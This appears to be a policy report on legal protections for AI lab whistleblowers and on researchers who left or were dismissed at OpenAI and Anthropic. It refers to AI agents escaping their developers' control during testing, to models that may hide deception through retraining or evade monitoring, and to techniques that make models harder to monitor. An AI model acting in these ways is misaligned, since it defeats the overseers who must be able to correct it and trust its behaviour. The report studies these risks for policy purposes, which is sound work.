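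Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, defends it as a meaningful law that Governor Newsom was willing to sign. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous AI safety bill, and Wiener softened this one to overcome industry opposition. Wiener told KQED that he does not consider the work finished. His argument is a fair defence of passing the law, but less of an answer to whether the threshold for protected reports should stay at 50 deaths.

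Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, also asked Newsom to veto SB 53. According to 林, it argued that the rules could conflict with those elsewhere and that a broad definition of risk could expose trade secrets and hurt competitiveness. The concern about trade secrets has some merit for documents that companies must publish. It is weaker for whistleblower reports, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports to other parts of government. California could therefore lower the threshold for reporting a danger to the Attorney General without revealing much to competitors.

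Limiting these reports to covered employees is easier to defend, because a company with thousands of staff will always have some who think its latest model is dangerous, and the Attorney General's lawyers cannot investigate every such concern. But the law already requires reasonable cause, which should exclude many of the weakest reports. Extending protection to contractors who test models would be a modest change, because they do much the same work as employees who are already protected.

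Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models continuously during training and evaluation for signs of a possible serious incident, and to maintain cybersecurity throughout development. These changes would not directly expand the whistleblower provisions, but they would help employees. An engineer who discovered that nobody was monitoring a training run could report a violation without having to argue that the lapse risked a catastrophe.

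### Enforcement in 2026

The first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project. In February 2026, it claimed that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that even if the relevant rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, according to Fortune (2026). Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires little more than that a company choose its own safety plan, describe it honestly and follow it.

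The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. An employee who reported a similar breach to the office might not learn whether it was investigating either, since SB 53 requires the company to update people who use its internal channel but does not require the Attorney General to update people who report to the state. The dispute also suggests that a breach is harder to establish when the framework is ambiguous. An employee may have reasonable cause to report a violation, and the company may still persuade the state that there was none.

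California took stronger action over the Hugging Face attack. By the end of September the state had opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November the state sued. The heading of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Unfair competition claims can rest on violations of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53.

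The state accuses OpenAI of testing models without adequate safeguards even though it knew they were dangerous, and of failing "to comply with its own internal policies". The second alleged failure is close to version one of the example, but it would breach SB 53's framework rule only if those policies were part of the framework OpenAI publishes under the law. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of those cases may have fallen outside the incident reporting rules, because a loss of control counts on its own only if it causes death or injury.

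Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it would keep working with the Attorney General. The state wants money and a court order to stop OpenAI's risky activities. A court could therefore restrict how the company tests its models, which SB 53's own penalties do not do. An employee with evidence that OpenAI was restarting such tests unsafely could send it to the Attorney General, and section 1102.5 would protect her if she had reasonable cause to believe that the tests broke the law.

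Four advocacy groups brought a wider case the same month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they cannot reliably control. Only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's civil penalties, but the groups can ask the court for an order under the Unfair Competition Law.

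No plaintiff in these cases is an employee claiming retaliation, so the cases are unlikely to establish who counts as a covered employee or how much evidence amounts to reasonable cause. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports it has reviewed from covered employees.

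## Which other laws protect staff who report outside the company?

A safety researcher who works outside California, or whose warning falls short of SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, must rely on other laws for protection. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal law protects people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud on investors, and state laws cover much of the rest. Some of the best protection for staff who object to a risk comes from general employment laws in New York and Britain.

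### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main proposal in the U.S. Congress is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with five senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem.

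The bill covers two kinds of report, and for both the person reporting needs only a reasonable belief that the problem exists. The first concerns an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. The second concerns an "AI violation", which means either a violation of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

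The wording about danger would help the researcher in version two, where the company broke no rule. She would not have to explain how the model might kill 50 people. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), federal employees have for decades been protected when they report "substantial and specific" dangers, and courts have not required a catastrophe.

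The words "failure to appropriately respond" are more of a problem. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI, object that no other federal whistleblower law contains them and that an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic. This is especially a problem when a model returns to service, because the company will already have responded by withdrawing the model, retraining it and running more tests, and the researcher will have failed to convince it that this was not enough. The analysis probably overstates the difficulty when it says she would have to establish that the response was inadequate, since the bill requires only a reasonable belief. But if the words were deleted, as the analysis recommends, she would not have to argue about the response at all.

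In version one, a company that skips a test in its published framework may violate SB 53, but SB 53 is a state law and the bill covers only violations of federal law. The researcher would do better to report the danger and mention the skipped test as evidence that the company had not dealt with it. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add violations of state AI laws. They also want it to protect employees who refuse unlawful orders, and outside evaluators, who usually have no contract of their own with the developer whose model they test.

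Under the bill, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Double back pay may cover less of the loss for people who hold much of their wealth in company shares, because the bill does not mention shares and the courts have not settled how to treat those an employee has yet to earn.

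Gitau and colleagues also want judges to be able to help an employee before she wins her case. The bill may already partly provide for this, because it adopts the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law that lets the Labor Department order reinstatement on a preliminary finding. The same procedure would give her only 90 days to file a complaint.

No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive these rights, and an employer could not force an employee into private arbitration first. However, the bill does not forbid a company from writing a clause that discourages reporting. An employee who reads that she may not speak to the government might never find out that the clause is void.

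Congress has made little progress with the bill. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, updated in June 2026, lists no Senate action since the bill was referred to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on the day Grassley introduced it, even though 22 advocacy groups had written to the committee's chairman, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Representative Jay Obernolte's House version, H.R. 3460, went to the Committee on Education and Workforce, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

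In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats that bill as one it must pass. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, and the protections were not yet law.

For now, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 offers limited help with confidentiality. It shields a person from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not prevent the company from dismissing her, and it does not address dangers that break no law.

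### Whether Congress will override the state laws

Obernolte, a California Republican, has also worked with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a national law for frontier AI. Their first draft, the Great American AI Act, came out in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would have protected employees who report violations of federal AI laws, but would not have made companies notify staff of their rights or provide an anonymous channel. The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development for three years, mainly affecting the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Its list of critical safety incidents left out a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls.

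The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, put deception back on the list. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) includes no whistleblower section. The bill would prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. A ban on retaliation does not obviously belong to any of these areas, and the bill preserves laws that apply to every industry, so general whistleblower laws would probably survive. The anonymous channel that SB 53 requires is less certain to survive, because a company could call it a form of incident reporting.

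None of this had passed by December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to committee on July 23. Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, and their draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

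An employee who reported in December 2026 could still rely on state law, although the Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already displaces some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, and Trahan now wants a federal minimum that leaves more protective state laws in place.

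### New York

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not appear to protect staff. The Future of Privacy Forum mentions California and Illinois, but not New York, when it describes state whistleblower provisions for AI developers.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects staff in every industry. Since January 2022 it has covered employees who report something they reasonably believe violates a law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It applies to current and former employees and to individual contractors. They may report to a supervisor or to almost any public body, including Congress, a state agency or the police.

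If the researcher worked in New York, she would have a reasonable claim to protection in both versions of the example. She would not need to show that the danger was catastrophic, or that her job involved assessing it. Section 740 also protects an employee who objects to a dangerous practice or refuses to take part in it. An engineer who refused to reconnect the model could use this protection if his belief about the danger was reasonable, even though the company had complied with its own framework.

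An employee generally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, unless she reasonably believes the danger is imminent and serious. If executives have overruled her, she has already made that effort. If the company retaliates, she has two years to sue. A court can order reinstatement, back pay and legal fees, as well as punitive damages for wilful or malicious conduct.

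Nobody seems to have tested section 740 on a warning about an AI model. The company would probably argue, as it could in California, that a suspicion of hidden deception is not specific enough.

### Illinois

Illinois's AI law, SB 315, protects staff. The governor signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. Shortly before the signing, the Future of Privacy Forum described its staff protections as similar to those in California's SB 53, including the notice of rights and the anonymous internal channel. The two laws also define catastrophic risk in much the same way, so staff who object to a model's return because of its risks would probably face the same obstacle in both states.

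Illinois employees may have broader protection under the state's general Whistleblower Act than under SB 315. Illinois expanded the Act from January 2025, although Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of legal violations. The Act now covers employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. They may tell a supervisor, an officer, a board member or a government agency. A researcher in Chicago could therefore rely on the Act for a danger too small or too uncertain to qualify under SB 315.

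### When a safety claim becomes a securities matter

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors and has no general authority over dangerous models. The SEC can act on a company's statement about safety if the statement is false or misleading, is connected with the sale or purchase of securities, and is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. These rules apply to private companies that sell shares to investors as well as to listed ones. In March 2024, two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI.

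Most general assurances, such as a promise to take safety seriously, are too vague to be legally misleading. In version one, suppose the company has told investors that it tests every model for deception before its engineers use it. That statement is specific, and the skipped test makes it false. The researcher would still need to explain why investors would care. One late test of an internal tool may not matter to them, but they would probably want to know if the company's most profitable model had been deceiving its developer.

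Version two is much harder to turn into a securities complaint because "We believe this model is safe" is an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about its basis. But in one of the court's examples, a company would not mislead investors by failing to mention that one junior lawyer doubted a practice that six senior colleagues had approved. An overruled researcher's position is close to that junior lawyer's. She would have a better case if most of the safety team had objected and the company had told investors that its experts were satisfied.

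Two federal laws protect people who report such statements. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of listed companies, and the Supreme Court has extended it to employees of their contractors. They may report suspected fraud on shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The remedies include reinstatement and back pay, but an employee has only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

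The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects only people who have reported to the SEC itself, including those who work for private companies. It provides for double back pay, and it entitles a whistleblower whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million to between 10% and 30% of the money collected.

### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break this rule just by asking staff to sign an agreement that restricts such reports, even if it never enforces it.

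In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements barred staff from disparaging the company, with no exception for reports to the SEC, required them to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up their right to whistleblower awards. They asked the SEC to investigate and to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork. Senator Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about the agreements that year, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

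The complaint concerned what staff could tell the government and did not depend on any model being unsafe, so the SEC could check it fairly easily by reading the agreements. But Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. It would not prohibit a clause that stopped an employee from warning a state health official about a model, so Gitau and colleagues want a similar rule in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

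### What Anthropic's listing adds

Anthropic's employees gained the protection of Sarbanes-Oxley when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The change mainly helps those who report inside the company. A researcher who tells her manager that Anthropic has misdescribed its testing to investors now has federal protection without going to the SEC first, as long as she reasonably believes the misdescription was shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules.

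The listing also requires Anthropic to publish regular financial reports and describe the main risks to its business. Employees can compare those descriptions with what they know. Courts have found that a company can mislead investors by describing a problem as something that might happen when it already has. If Anthropic warned that its models "could" evade monitoring after one had done so on an important project, an employee might have something to report.

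Sarbanes-Oxley also requires a listed company's audit committee to accept anonymous complaints from staff, but only about accounting and auditing. An objection to a model's return to service doesn't fit that channel unless it affects the accounts.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Each country implements the directive through its own laws, so the details vary.

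The directive covers more people than the American laws. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors, and people who work for contractors and suppliers, so many outside evaluators would qualify. Anyone who reports must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. No contract can waive the directive's protections. If someone shows that she reported and then suffered a penalty, the employer has to prove that it penalized her for other reasons.

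Under the EU's whistleblower directive, an employee may report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the office ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. The directive also protects employees who disclose information publicly in some cases, such as when authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

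On paper, the directive protects only objections that allege a breach, but the AI Act makes this limit matter less. Developers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which can include a loss of control over the model. A developer that returns a model to service without dealing with such a risk may be breaching that duty. The directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without technically violating them. The researcher in version two could therefore argue that the retraining did not adequately mitigate the risk. The company would reply that the Act requires it to manage risk and that it has done so.

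The AI Act mainly governs models that companies place on the European market. Its preamble suggests that the Act may not cover a model returned to service only for a company's internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are unaffected. The researcher has a better claim if customers in Europe already use the model, or if her company's engineers build its European products with it. Staff in San Francisco can report to the AI Office too, but they may struggle to get a European court to protect their jobs.

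### The United Kingdom

British law suits an objection about risk better than almost any other, which matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing. These include a breach of a legal obligation and danger to "the health or safety of any individual", whether the danger has already arisen or is likely to. The danger does not have to affect a minimum number of people or involve a broken rule, and the worker does not need a job in AI safety.

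The word "likely" may still cause trouble. An employment tribunal in an earlier case took it to mean more probable than not, and few researchers would claim that a model of doubtful safety will probably injure someone. Staff may be safer disclosing that the company has broken a legal duty or is concealing evidence of a danger.

A worker can disclose the information to her employer, a member of Parliament or an official on a list of "prescribed persons", such as the Health and Safety Executive. As of 2025 the list did not include a dedicated AI regulator. She can go to someone else, even a journalist, under stricter conditions. One way to qualify is to have already told her employer substantially the same thing, as an overruled researcher has. She must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and be able to show that the disclosure was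 reasonable in the circumstances.

Tribunals can award unlimited compensation to an employee dismissed for whistleblowing. They can also order the employer to keep paying the employee until the case ends, if the employee applies within seven days of losing the job. A contract term is void to the extent that it tries to prevent a protected disclosure.

### Which laws cover a risk objection

| Law | Breach objection | Risk objection | Status in December 2026 |
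|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal law only | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately to a danger | Not enacted |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Yes | Yes, for a substantial and specific danger to the public | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Probably only for catastrophic risk | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Yes | Yes, for a substantial and specific danger | In force |
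| US securities law | Only if the company misled investors | No | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, for the AI Act | Only as a failure to mitigate systemic risk | In force |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes, for legal obligations | Yes, for a likely danger to anyone's health or safety | In force |

A breach objection based only on a voluntary promise may have to rely on the danger as well.

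Which of these laws protects the researcher depends largely on where she works. Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco, where an objection about risk has to meet SB 53's catastrophic threshold to be protected. A colleague in the New York or London office who raised the same doubt about the same model could have considerably better protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do most for staff in California, since it would give them a standard for reporting danger close to New York's existing one.

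## What happened to staff who left or were dismissed?

None of the best-known people who left AI companies over safety is known to have left because a particular model was returned to service. Those who resigned mostly objected to their company's overall direction, and most of the dismissals turned into disputes about confidential information. These cases are still the best evidence of what an overruled researcher risks and what she might achieve by leaving.

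| Person | Departure | Main concern | Where they had raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 | Weak protection against theft of models and research | Colleagues, executives, then directors |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 | Whether OpenAI would handle very powerful AI responsibly | The chief executive |
| Jan Leike | Resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 | Too little priority and computing power for safety | Company leaders |
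| A senior safety executive | OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 | A product launch and child safety | Inside the company |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | OpenAI dismissed them around October 1, 2026 | Models becoming harder to monitor | Balesni had discussed it with executives and directors |
| Jacob Coxon | Resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 | A race to build self-improving AI | No earlier report known |
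| David Robinson | Resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 | Too little care between launches | No earlier report known |

### Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its model weights and research secrets. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he first showed it to colleagues and a couple of executives, who mostly found it helpful. After a security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to some of the directors.

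He said that the directors then pressed executives about security, and that he received a formal warning for going to the board. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking information. He said the supposed leak was a different document, a set of ideas about future safety measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. He said this was normal practice at the time, and that the company told him the earlier memo was why it was dismissing him rather than warning him again.

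OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. A spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the company disagreed with his description of its security. She added that OpenAI had dealt with one breach he had discussed, and told its board about it, before he joined.

Aschenbrenner got further than most objectors because directors read his memo and, if he is right, acted on it. The memo's effect is less clear. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. The appointment suggests that directors cared about security, but nobody has publicly connected it with the memo.

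Today's law would probably treat his two documents differently. Directors probably count as people with authority over an employee, so SB 53 could protect him for sending them the memo if he was a covered employee and had reasonable cause to think that a stolen model posed a catastrophic danger. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would suit his case better because it directly covers security lapses, but Congress has not passed it. Neither would protect him for sending the second document to outside researchers. In a lawsuit under SB 53, the formal warning would help him show that the memo contributed to his dismissal, but OpenAI would argue that it would have dismissed him for the leak anyway.

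### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He told the New York Times that he had urged Sam Altman, the chief executive, to put more of the company's effort into safety. Altman seemed to agree, but Kokotajlo saw little change.

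Kokotajlo also complained to the newspaper about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, which went ahead without the required safety review. Of all the complaints by people who resigned, this comes closest to a breach objection. But it concerned a model's first use, and he offered it as one example of a wider problem.

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned). Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox, which also barred staff from revealing that the agreement existed.

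Altman said he had not known about the equity provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained such provisions. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

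This is the clearest case of a departure changing a company's behaviour. Kokotajlo's refusal gave the press a specific story, and OpenAI withdrew the exact terms people had complained about. The complaint had advantages that few safety objections share. Anyone could read the agreement and see what was wrong with it, and OpenAI lost little by dropping the terms. Convincing the public that a retrained model is still deceptive would be much harder, and keeping that model switched off could cost the company far more.

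Anthropic had used similar non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024, one of its founders said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. In the Responsible Scaling Policy it published that October, the company promised not to use such terms to discourage public warnings about safety.

SB 53 now bars companies from using contracts to prevent protected reports, but it does not protect public criticism. A developer could still try to pay a departing researcher not to criticize it in the press. Kokotajlo's public warning would have little more protection under SB 53 than it had in 2024.

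### Jan Leike and the Superalignment team

Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. He resigned in May 2024 after what he described as a long disagreement with the company's leaders over priorities. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

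OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Fortune reported soon after Leike's departure that the company never kept the promise and repeatedly turned down the team's requests. If so, Leike was objecting partly to a broken public commitment, but the commitment was not in a safety framework, and he had no outside body to enforce it.

OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic to lead similar work. On May 28, less than two weeks after his posts, OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee. The departures may have hastened that decision, but the company was also preparing to train its next major model and still facing anger over its exit agreements. The committee initially included Altman, an odd choice given Leike's complaints about the company's leadership, but Altman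 left it in September 2024.

Today's whistleblower laws would have done little to help Leike. A shortage of computing power is not usually illegal, and he would have had to explain how it created a specific danger. He also resigned, and laws against retaliation do not require a company to give a safety team what it asks for.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The researcher in version two of the example has the same problem.

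The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. The companies would stop using agreements or threats to equity to prevent criticism about risk. They would create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would let staff discuss risks publicly as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They would not punish people who published confidential information about risks after these processes had failed.

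OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was important and already had ways for staff to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. SB 53 has since put part of the second principle into law by requiring large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel whose reports reach directors. The law does not require a channel to an independent organisation, and its protections fall well short of the fourth principle.

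The independent organisation would have helped in disputes about technical evidence. A group with the right expertise could examine a model's reasoning and judge whether retraining had removed a behaviour or hidden it. Most directors and government lawyers could not do this on their own. In 2026, contact with outside safety groups became part of the dispute over why OpenAI had dismissed three more researchers.

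### An executive who opposed a launch

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said her departure was unrelated to those objections. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied.

Her case resembles the example in one important way, because she opposed a particular decision to make a product available, although that decision concerned a launch rather than a model's return. The timing is suspicious but doesn't show that OpenAI punished her for objecting, since a company can discover real misconduct by someone who has recently raised a concern. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

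SB 53 had just taken effect when OpenAI dismissed her, but it probably would not have covered her objection as a report of danger, because harm to children can be very serious without being a catastrophe as the law defines one. She would have had a better claim if she had reasonable cause to believe the launch broke another law, such as one protecting children, and had told someone with authority over her. OpenAI would still have given its own reason for dismissing her, and a court would have had to decide whether to believe it.

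### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the newspaper's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The newspaper did not name the organisation or identify the information. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the newspaper also did not connect the dismissals with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

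The three researchers' roles made it easy to suspect a connection. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In CBS News's *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

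Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council. They published the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on October 8. In it, they denied acting outside the mandates of their jobs and denied being the source of a September article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make models harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own efforts to get several companies to limit such techniques.

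Each of them described a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." The company did not tell him which communications it meant.

Balesni said he learned in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable. The three researchers said he discussed this work with directors and senior executives, checked with his managers, and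 removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang's case was about her access to an executive's email, which she said the company had given her to help with recruiting. She said that when she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. Messages from the executive's account appeared among her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked again for her access to be removed.

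OpenAI has not published its evidence. In its October 9 reply, it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with METR, an outside evaluation group. It is unclear from this wording whether communication with METR was one of the reasons for the dismissals.

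The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The three have given specific explanations, but they know only part of what they were accused of, and they have an obvious interest in giving the most innocent version of events. OpenAI may have privacy or legal reasons for withholding details. It also has a real interest in stopping staff from passing unreleased techniques to outsiders, even well-meaning ones. But if the company gave Korbak no examples of what he had done wrong, other employees who work with evaluators have good reason to worry about making the same mistake.

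No public evidence shows that any of the three opposed the July restart of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, or that OpenAI dismissed them for contesting a decision about a particular model. They did object to companies making models harder to monitor, and Korbak had worked on why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become less useful for monitoring. That objection would be relevant to many decisions about whether a model is safe to return to service, including the one in the example.

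### Why an outside safety group is not a protected recipient

SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect only reports made to government bodies or to certain people inside the company, such as a researcher's superiors. METR is a private nonprofit, so neither law covers reports to it, even though its staff had been invited into OpenAI's offices.

Legal protection depends on who receives the disclosure, however serious its content. If the researcher in the example had solid evidence that her company's model was about to cause a catastrophe, the law could protect her if she sent it to the Attorney General, but not if she sent it only to METR. This is awkward because METR would probably understand the evidence faster.

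There are sensible reasons for the limit. Lawmakers can require officials to protect trade secrets and give them powers to investigate, but it would be hard to decide which private groups deserved the same trust. Without the limit, an employee could give a valuable technique to almost any organisation that calls itself a safety group. California could address this by keeping a list of approved evaluators who accept duties of confidentiality, much as Britain keeps its list of prescribed persons.

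The three might still have claims based on what they told people inside OpenAI. If Balesni warned an executive or director about a specific catastrophic danger, that warning could be protected even though his conversations with outsiders were not. If he could show that the warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to explain the dismissal in court, which it has so far declined to do in public. None of the three is known to have sued.

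A researcher who wants an outside opinion on a returned model should get written permission that names the organisation and the material she may share. If her managers refuse, she can either ask them to arrange the review or take the evidence to a protected recipient herself. She should not rely on what colleagues normally do, since both Aschenbrenner and the three say they followed the norms of the time.

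### What OpenAI changed after the dismissals

Korbak and colleagues mainly recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and the rest of the field. They feared that the company would use their dismissals as a reason to end or restrict its work with METR. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations.

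OpenAI said that it agreed with the recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. According to NPR, an unnamed research leader told staff in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. These assurances added little, since OpenAI had already made the promise about evaluators in September. Employees are also unlikely to be reassured when the company agrees with people it has just dismissed. Clear rules would do more for the remaining staff, who the three said were now afraid to speak.

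### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, rather than on the safety staff, and so helped to build the systems he was worried about. In a post on X, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and said he was leaving the industry.

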